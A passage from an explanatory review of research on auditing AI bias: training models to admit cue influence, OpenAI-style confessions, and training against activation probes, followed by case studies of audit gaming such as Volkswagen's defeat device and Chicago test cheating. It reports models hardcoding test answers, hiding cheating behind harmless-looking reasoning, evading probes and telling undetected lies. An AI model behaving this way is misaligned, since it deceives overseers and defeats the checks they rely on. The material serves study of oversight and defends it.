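A hit is an answer that the cue changed and that the simulator attributes to the cue after reading the reasoning, while a false alarm is an answer that the simulator attributes to the cue although the cue didn't change it. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and Potts raised the hit rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. A false-alarm rate of 3% would give a G-mean of √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 0.92. The simulator's predictions barely improved when it saw only the answer, so the gain came from the reasoning.

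Asking models for faithful reasoning worked much less well than training them. Four prompts were tried on Qwen3-235B, including one that told it to leave out nothing that mattered. The best prompt described the test itself and raised the G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made almost no difference.

Most of the method's efficiency comes from rewriting. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning alone, with the same simulator supplying the reward, training could reinforce a good admission only after the model happened to produce one. Reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two. It also generalized less well to new cues, leveling off at about 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. It lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length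 about the same.

In Hase and Potts's comparison on MMLU, their method, counterfactual simulation training, raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. This comparison may understate the benefit of verbalization fine-tuning, the older method, because Llama's rate of naming cues rose most during the reinforcement learning that followed fine-tuning. Hase and Potts did not test whether models trained with their method would still admit to following cues when rewarded for doing so.

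### Where the admissions do not carry over

The training cues all suggested that a particular answer was right. Hase and Potts also tried cues suggesting that an answer was wrong, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. These changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as the persuading cues did (18% of the time, compared with 22%). But training on them raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, whereas training on persuading cues raised it from 34% to 72%. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalize to new questions.

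Hase and Potts connect this to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. If that is the reason, a sentence about religion might not cause the same trouble, because it contains no negation even when it counts against the applicant. But nobody has tested this, so a lender would need to measure admissions separately for approvals and rejections.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general pairs, in which a language model wrote a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets the improvement came only from changes in the answers, not the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU. They trained separate models for cues and for general questions, and the skill did not transfer between the two.

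A further experiment suggests why. The researchers moved the cue to the other version of the question, so the model had to explain how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a remark about code comments didn't help when the test used a professor's opinion. A model judging a loan application faces a milder form of the same problem. It can see every detail, but any of a hundred might have decided the outcome, and nothing obvious marks the one it should explain.

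### Why an admission does not remove the influence

Counterfactual simulation training allows the model to keep following the cue. In one example, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and asks whether this was wrong, adding that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answers no without mentioning her opinion. After training, it reasons that most people would disapprove, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answers no.

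The loan model would then still make different decisions because of applicants' religion. But it could pass the audit, which stops reporting a bias once the model cites it in more than 30% of flipped pairs. Llama's rate of 43% after fine-tuning would be high enough.

Rewarding a model for admitting a cue's influence can strengthen that influence, because the model can earn the reward only when the cue has influenced it. In Hase and Potts's method, the model's reasoning usually corrects the simulator's prediction only when the cue changed the model's answer. Giving those examples extra weight therefore trains the model both to admit the cue's influence and to give the cued answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence roughly constant in sufficiently large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase it. With a lower weight, the influence sometimes fell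 while the simulator became more accurate.

Turpin and colleagues raise a related concern about harder tasks, where a model can exploit a flaw in the reward only by reasoning about it. Teaching the model to write about exploits might lead it to explore some it would otherwise have missed.

Admissions are still useful if the developer uses them to find and fix whatever rewards the influence, or to discard affected answers. Turpin and colleagues recommend both uses and advise against penalizing admissions. A developer who penalized them would be repeating Baker and colleagues' experiment with a model that had just learned to make its influences easy to detect.

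It is also unclear how accurately these admissions describe what happened inside the model. The reasoning in the donut example follows the pattern in the rewriting instructions, first arguing for one answer and then deferring to the cue. Training may have changed how the model reaches its answer, so that it now does what it describes. Or the cue may influence the answer through the same process as before, and the model may have only learned to add the explanation. The simulator's prediction would be right in both cases. A monitor could use the admissions in either case, but in the second they are more likely to fail on cues unlike those in training.

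### How false alarms expose stock admissions

A model that always claims to be influenced gets a G-mean of zero, and a model that makes fewer false claims of influence still loses points for them. For example, a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 50% would give a G-mean of 0.66.

But the G-mean gives equal weight to the two error rates, even when one kind of case is much rarer than the other. Suppose religion decides 93 of 2,500 loan applications, and the model matches the SNLI result, with a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. It would correctly report religion's influence in 81 cases and wrongly report it in 72 of the other 2,407. Nearly half of its reports would be false. Someone reviewing a single decision could not rely on such a report, although the lender could still learn from a sudden increase in reports that something had changed.

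Some models make false admissions without being trained to. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as promoting itself or making up citations. It did this on 7 or 8 of 40 questions about each trait, while two Qwen models did so on at most one. Some of these admissions may have been true, since a model can make up citations without special training. Still, the difference between the models means a developer should measure false alarms before training rather than assume they start at zero.

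Chance also affects the hit rate. When gpt-oss-120b samples its answers at random, two responses to the same cue-free question disagree 4% of the time. Its answer changed 16% of the time when a test cue was added, so up to about a quarter of those changes might have happened without the cue. If the model said the cue caused one of these changes, the false admission would still count as a hit.

Turpin and colleagues found admissions that are harder to classify. On questions without any cue, their fine-tuned model sometimes wrote that it was biased toward one of the first options it had considered. This could be a stock phrase left over from training. It could also be true, because the order of the options influences some models, in which case the training revealed an influence that nobody was testing for. Reordering the options and checking whether the answer changed would show whether the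 statement was true.

### Whether other kinds of faithfulness improve as well

A developer might hope that training a model to name cues would make it more faithful in general. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with other measures of faithfulness in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three small models on one measure at a time and checked whether scores on the other measures improved.

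Four of the measures alter the written reasoning and test how this affects the answer. If the model relies on its reasoning, then cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or replacing the text with meaningless symbols should make the original answer less likely, but paraphrasing should not. Another measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and tests whether the answer changes.

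For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on the chosen measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst.

| Trained on | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One way of altering the text | The other three ways | 96 of 144 |
| One way of altering the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Measures based on the text or the prompt | 47 of 55 |

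If the measures were unrelated, about half of the cases would improve by chance, so the measures are clearly related. But the gains were small, and some measures conflicted. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to react to changes in its reasoning may also react to changes in wording that shouldn't matter.

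They left out the test of whether a model names a cue because its results depend so much on how the judge defines an acknowledgment. Their experiment therefore cannot show how training models to name cues would affect the other measures. There is some reason to expect only a weak connection between them. Zaman and Srivastava found that in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the naming test passed another test of faithfulness. A model that has learned to name cues might still write reasoning that has little effect on its answer.

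### Confessing in a separate report

OpenAI has tried moving the admission out of the reasoning and into a separate output. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether its answer did it, and notes any doubts or judgment calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it cheated to earn it.

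A model could try to fool this judge too, but they argue that honesty will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader then earns more reward. Denying the trick in the confession might also work 50% of the time. But an honest confession might succeed 90% of the time, because the model can easily show how it tricked the grader and the judge can easily check this.

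The researchers tested the argument by using one weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing failures in the answers. But its accuracy on confessions rose to nearly 100%, because it could verify a miscount once the confession pointed to the sentence.

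In later tests on other kinds of misbehavior, training made the model more likely to admit in its confessions what it had done, and had little effect on the confessions when it had done nothing wrong. One exception was a test that gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose. In that test, the model more often admitted after training that it gave wrong answers, without saying that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

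Confessions look less promising for biases and cues. Barak and colleagues tried them on OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can detect the influence of a hint or a bias. A monitor with the confession often did worse than one with the chain of thought, though adding confessions helped in some cases. The researchers say this is unsurprising because confessions are about wrongdoing, and being influenced often isn't wrongdoing. They also found that models are less likely to confess to failures caused by real confusion than to intentional ones. A bias that makes the same income look suspicious in one application and strong in another is more like confusion.

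The argument for honesty is also weaker here because it assumes the judge can verify an admission. Nothing in a single loan application shows that religion changed the decision, so the judge has no evidence against a confident denial. Ferreira and colleagues see the same weakness in ordinary preference training, where the reward model cannot check an explanation against how the model made its decision. A lender could give the judge both versions of each application, but then the confession would add little to what the audit already found.

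Like admissions in the reasoning, confessions report misbehavior without preventing it. The model keeps its reward for cheating even when it confesses, so confessing gives it no reason to stop. A model may also confess honestly to what the developer asks about but never mention what the developer didn't think to ask. But models can learn to admit to more than the training examples cover. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a related method, self-report fine-tuning, in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives.

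Training the same parameters to do the task and to report on it could change how the model does the task. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training a small set of extra parameters to report honestly, which the developer switches off while the model does the task.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also leave the original model unchanged. They remove a hint from a question, record whether the model's answer changes, and train a copy to predict the result. Copies generally explained the original better than other models did, including more capable ones, which suggests that a model has some usable information about its own workings. A lender could train a copy of the loan model on the audit's pairs to predict when removing the sentence about religion would change a decision. Because the deployed model would get no reward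 from these predictions, the training would not teach it to hide anything.

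## Using a model's internal activations as a training signal or as a check

Admissions and confessions are text, and a model can learn to write text that earns reward whether or not it is true. A developer could instead examine the loan model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers often do this with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. The simplest kind calculates

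score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive responses score above zero and honest ones below. They usually report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A developer can run a probe on a finished model's activations as a check, or lower the model's reward during training whenever the probe fires. Training on a probe might avoid a weakness of training on the reasoning, because a model can easily leave religion out of its explanation but may find it harder to use religion without leaving a detectable trace in its activations. Experiments give this idea some support, but they also show that training can change the activations without removing the behavior.

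### Detecting what the reasoning leaves out

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. For cases where a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they trained probes to predict whether it would have chosen the same answer without the hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which was given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

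The probes may owe some of this success to detecting that the hinted answer conflicts with what the model knows, rather than detecting the hint's influence. That could work fairly well, because a model that knows the right answer will usually choose it with or without a hint, so a hint that makes no difference will often be a correct one. This shortcut isn't available for loan decisions. The probes also learned from thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions.

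*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested probes on models whose reasoning had become misleading. It reproduced Baker and colleagues' result in open models, which learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating on coding tasks. One environment used basic Python problems that could be solved honestly, and the other rewarded only cheating. Linear probes on the activations during the reasoning still caught most of the cheating.

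But recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. False alarms are also hard to measure in the environment that rewarded only cheating, because a trained model may produce few honest attempts there. Since no reward depended on the probes, the result supports using them as a check but doesn't show what would happen if a developer used them as a training signal.

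A probe may also detect the wrong thing. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, probes on a Llama model identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's next action reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common action. Similarly, a probe meant to detect religious bias could instead detect whether an application mentions religion.

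### Adjusting the model to lower a probe's score

The most direct way to train on a probe is to make its score part of the training loss. The training algorithm then calculates how each model parameter affects the score and adjusts the parameters to lower it. This may change the model's behavior, or it may only move the activations across the probe's dividing line.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against a probe reduced models' harmfulness much more when the researchers kept updating the probe on the model's current activations. With a fixed probe, two models that complied with harmful requests soon satisfied the probe completely, but their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with updated probes also made Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, less likely to contradict its stated beliefs under pressure.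 Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once, without a loss of general ability.

Probes trained from scratch afterward separated honest from dishonest examples about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. This is encouraging, because repeated updating might have changed dishonesty into a form that no simple probe could detect. But the examples came from an existing dataset, so these probes may not catch the lies that the trained model still tells.

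As a side effect, the models trained in the harmfulness experiments almost never refused a request outright. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. Penalizing a property with a probe doesn't specify what a good response looks like, so a lender would have to check that the loan model's decisions were still sensible as well as less biased.

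### Using a probe's score as a reward

Reinforcement learning usually applies the penalty less directly. In simplified form, each response changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(task reward − λ × probe score) × ∇ log P(response)

where λ sets the size of the penalty and the last term is the direction that makes the response more likely. The probe's score is only a number here. It can make a response less common, but the algorithm never calculates how to produce the same response with different activations.

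Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, proved this point and tested what happens in practice. They gave models programming problems along with the test that would score the solution, so a model could *hardcode* the expected answer instead of solving the problem. A penalty on long answers made hardcoding the higher-reward option. The researchers distinguished three outcomes.

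| Outcome | What the model does | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | Solves the problem | With a large enough probe penalty and a strong enough pull toward the original model |
| **Obfuscated policy** | Hardcodes, and writes text that keeps the probe's score low, typically by justifying the hack | When the probe was penalized but these conditions were too weak |
| **Obfuscated activations** | Hardcodes, while its activations change so that the probe no longer fires | During reinforcement learning, with or without a probe penalty |

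*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review from the research group Aether, gives figures for the last outcome. During ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The share of responses endorsing hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, which suggests the models had come to represent hardcoding as honest. Adding a probe penalty did not make the activations drift further.

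Retraining a general deception probe after reinforcement learning did not solve the problem, but training a new probe on examples of hardcoding did, with an AUC of 1.00. So a probe can stop working even if nobody trains the model against it, and repairing it may require new examples of the exact behavior the developer is worried about.

*KL regularization* pulls the model toward the original by lowering the reward as its response probabilities move away from those of a reference model, here the original. Hardcoded answers and elaborate excuses for them were unlikely under the honest original model, so learning to produce them reduced the reward. When the KL and probe penalties were both high enough, all four models that Taufeeque and colleagues studied could learn honest behavior. They passed the tests as often as models trained without any incentive to cheat.

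An earlier experiment shows how much these settings can matter. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to help label truthful and deceptive responses, such as an assistant telling an executive that nothing unusual had happened when its log recorded an incident. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share p of lies, a lie chosen at random earns

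2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which beats the truth only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. But models trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time even when the probe caught nearly 70%. At that rate a random lie would earn about −0.1 points, so the models must have learned to tell the kinds of lie that escaped. Models trained on a fixed set of paired responses, which gave them less chance to discover such lies, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

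KL regularization made a large difference when the probe caught about 70% of lies. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and regularization multiplies the reference model's odds of telling an undetected lie instead of the truth by

exp(reward advantage / β)

where β is the strength of the regularization. Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every million truthful answers, and the lie earns 1 extra point. With β at 0.1, the trained model would lie about 2% of the time. With β at 0.05, it would lie more than 99% of the time. Cundy and Gleave saw a similar pattern, with undetected lies making up about 90% of responses at values below 0.05 and deception falling toward zero as β rose. Much of the honesty in such a model depends on the reference model being honest, which a lender can't assume about a loan model that already favors some religions.

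The proof about reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that a penalty won't change the activations. Aether's review describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which models earned reward for harmful responses that a probe failed to detect. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so training had changed the activations themselves. No honest response could earn the reward, and the review suggests that this made evasion more likely.

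### Whether to keep probes out of training

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the model's method of reaching it or the technique they use to inspect that method. Developers need the technique to detect misbehavior, and training on it could make it useless. The fixed-probe experiment is an example. Training succeeded completely by the probe's measure, but the models kept complying with harmful requests.

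Aether's review accepts the need for independent checks but rejects a ban on training with internals. It endorses a rule from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, under which developers may train on some measures of good behavior as long as they hold out others that are not correlated with the ones used in training. The review also argues that probes suit this rule better than monitors that read the model's reasoning. A developer can hold out probes trained on other data or other layers. But if an influence disappears from the reasoning, every monitor that reads the reasoning will miss it.

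Some results support this position. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting or retracting made-up claims. Aether's review reports that the trained model was 58% less likely to make things up when it ran with the probes, and that the probes still worked after training. The researchers applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed each response, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. The review also cites an experiment on coding problems in which a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated reward hacking in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

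The two sides disagree mainly about how independent the remaining checks would be. The ICML study suggests that probes can work after a monitor of the reasoning has failed. But in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, general deception probes from before and after training failed together, so holding back a second probe is not enough if it relies on the same signal. Cundy and Gleave recommend a held-out monitor even when a developer meets their other conditions. For a lender, the obvious choice of held-out monitor is the paired audit, because it compares decisions and doesn't depend on activations.

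### What each side would need to show for social bias

Neither Taufeeque and colleagues nor the ICML study measured social bias. A deception probe might not detect such bias, because a model can truthfully report a biased judgment.

A probe for religion would have the opposite problem of firing on nearly every application that states the applicant's religion, including the many where religion doesn't affect the decision. Penalizing the model when the probe fires would lower the score of every response to such an application by a similar amount, so the penalty would do little to train the model to decide fairly.

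The people who would reserve probes for checking therefore need to show that a probe can detect religion's *effect* on a decision. Mirtaheri and Belkin's method is a starting point, since a lender could label each decision by whether it flipped in the audit. But in the illustrative loan audit, chance could account for 262 of the 355 flips, so most of those labels would be wrong. The lender would need to sample many decisions on each version of an application and label the application by the difference in approval rates between versions. Mirtaheri and Belkin caution that they tested only explicit hints in multiple-choice questions and that more implicit biases still need study.

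A probe that predicts a biased answer may also fail to identify what caused it. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that probes could often predict from a model's activations whether it would choose a stereotyped answer. But activations late in the reasoning may already reflect the coming answer, whatever caused it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found internal features associated with race and ethnicity, but the biased behavior persisted after the researchers reversed the most active neurons. A probe could therefore find those features without finding what causes the bias.

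They would also need to show that the probe could detect bias in realistic applications. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that probes separate demographic groups almost perfectly when every text contains an explicit marker, and much less well when few do. Suppose only 30% of applications contain any clue to religion, and a probe detects every clue. It can then tell apart two applicants of different religions unless neither application has a clue, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time. In those cases it is right half the time, so its AUC is 1 − 0.49/2, or about 0.76. With weaker clues or a small sample, the result could look like chance, and Hai and Li argue that an auditor should then report the test as underpowered rather than the model as unbiased.

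Anyone who trains a model on its internal activations has to show that its decisions become fairer, and an older experiment suggests that a detector's failure to find demographic information would not be enough to show this. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained text classifiers to defeat a detector that was learning to identify writers' demographic traits from the classifiers' internal representations. The detector's performance fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterward on the same representations did substantially better than chance. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) later reported better removal with an improved method. Both studies used models much older than today's chatbots.

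Whether a new probe should still be able to detect a concept after training depends on the goal. If the concept is dishonesty, developers keep a way to monitor it. But if the training was supposed to make a model blind to religion and a new probe can still detect religion, the training has failed, although the model's decisions could still be fair. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses using a probe to train a race-blind hiring model and warns that the model could spread the concept of race across its activations in a form the probe misses. That would be more likely if the task reward favored using race, as it favored using nationality in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment.

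A convincing test would start with a loan model that has a measured bias. Researchers would train copies of it with and without a probe penalty, using the same task reward. They would then change applicants' religion in new applications, including applications that only hint at it, and compare how much each copy's approval rates change. They would also need to vary whether the task reward favors the bias, since a method that works only when it doesn't would not work for a lender whose past decisions were biased.

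## How firms and public bodies have gamed audits

When a government attaches penalties or rewards to a measurement, firms and public bodies can improve the thing being measured or only the measurement. A developer who trains a model on an audit faces the same two possibilities. Researchers have documented both responses to regulation and, in several cases, measured the size of each.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. In its original form, the law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programs. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the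 more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops being informative. In the loan model's case, its mentions of religion would no longer track religion's influence. Under Campbell's law, the activity itself can also get worse, as when a school teaches only what the test covers. Both laws describe tendencies, so a regulator can't use them to predict how much of an improvement in the numbers will be real.

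### Software that recognized the test

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it has to submit results from a standard emissions test, in which the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds.

In its plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted how it had passed this test. In 2006 it was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. Supervisors realized they couldn't design an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognized the published speed sequence. When the software detected a test, the car met the limits. On the road, the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the car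 sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 Volkswagen cars emitted pollution at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Regulators could not have discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions by repeating the laboratory test. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) found them by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the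 company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Polluters who know when an audit will take place can also game it without any deception about the measurement itself. US counties must keep particulate pollution below federal limits. When a county fails, its factories face stricter rules, and the county can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites sample only once every six days, because this costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance.

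Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on all six days of the cycle. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, and the five unmonitored days hardly differed from one another. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day calendar, so this pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the schedule. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day site had closed.

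The gap was small on average but much larger when a county had more to lose. It was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the level of the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below the limit.

Pollution really did fall on monitored days, though only briefly. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken a sample and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting their emissions on those days rather than postponing them. Local governments probably helped, since they were 10% more likely to begin a public air quality warning on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy.

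The results could mislead even if nobody falsified a reading. Samples from monitored days would understate average pollution over the whole cycle by about 1.3% with a gap of 1.6%, and by about 5.5% with a gap of 7%. Sampling every three days seems to have mostly solved the problem, since the gap around those sites was below 0.3% and statistically insignificant. Zou warns, however, that some of those sites still showed signs of gaming.

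Other local governments seem to have interfered with the measurements. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to shut down when the local government expected bad air, and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. China's central government suspected local tampering too. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of one kind of particulate pollution rose 35% immediately after Chinese cities automated their monitoring.

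### Higher test scores without more learning

Chicago's public schools tested students with a multiple-choice exam called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Before 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to follow a child's progress. The school system then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. If a school didn't improve, the system could close it and dismiss its staff. It also stopped promoting students in some grades if their scores were too low.

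Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers or administrators who had cheated to raise scores, for example by changing students' answers. They combined two signs. One was an unusually large gain in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain the next year, as expected if the students hadn't learned the material. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs rarely occurred together in ordinary classrooms, but large swings in scores were much more common in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers.

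Jacob and Levitt estimated from this excess that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true rate was probably higher. When they tested their method by altering real answer sheets to give half of a class six extra correct answers, it caught the change less than 60% of the time.

Cheating increased after the reforms, but only in low-achieving classrooms. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the two new policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points. These were large increases, since the average rate was 1.1%. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms with students from several grades, where it was harder to do because students took different versions of the exam.

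In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much each group's reading scores had risen since the previous year, in points on the exam's standard scale.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original exam | Gain on the retest a few weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gains and suspicious answers** | 28.8 | 12.6 |
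| **Suspicious answers without large gains** | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| **Large gains and ordinary answers** | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| **Chosen at random (reading and math combined)** | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The retest separated two groups of classrooms that had both scored very well on the original exam. Classrooms with suspicious answers lost more than half of their gain, while those with ordinary answers kept all of theirs. High scores alone therefore weren't a sign of cheating, and a school system that distrusted every large gain would have penalized some of its best teachers. Similarly, a model that suddenly passes a bias audit may have genuinely improved.

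### An audit reform that reduced pollution

The audits in these cases failed partly because of how regulators had designed them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test whether a better design could produce honest reports and lower emissions.

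Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. The regulator can fine a plant, close it or cut off its water and electricity. These threats were credible, because about a tenth of the plants in the experiment had had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before it began.

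But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480), though a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants. A random half stayed in the existing system, and the other half entered a new one with four changes:

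- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

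Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent readings in both groups. A few months later, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors** | 73% | 39% |
| **Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks** | 19% | 14% |
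| **Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | About 5% |
| **Readings of all pollutants within the limit in the final survey** | 57% | 60% |

Under the old system, auditors reported nearly three quarters of particulate readings as just under the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it. A reading in that range let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The backchecks found that 59% of the readings were actually over the limit.

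The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the drop didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the backchecks found.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

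The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, however, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. One measure of water pollution shows how this could happen. Biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use in the wastewater, averaged 191 milligrams per liter in backchecks of plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, compared with a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams per liter, would still leave the average at more than four times the limit.

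The regulator's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Once the reports became accurate, the worst polluters therefore faced a much higher risk of these penalties than plants slightly over the limit.

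The average reduction depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Paying for accuracy probably helped, since pollution reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when these payments began. Some of the changes would probably have failed alone. With a higher fee but no backchecks, for example, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings.

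Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The reform ran for only two years, and they caution that auditors might eventually have colluded with the people checking them.

### Where the comparison with training fails

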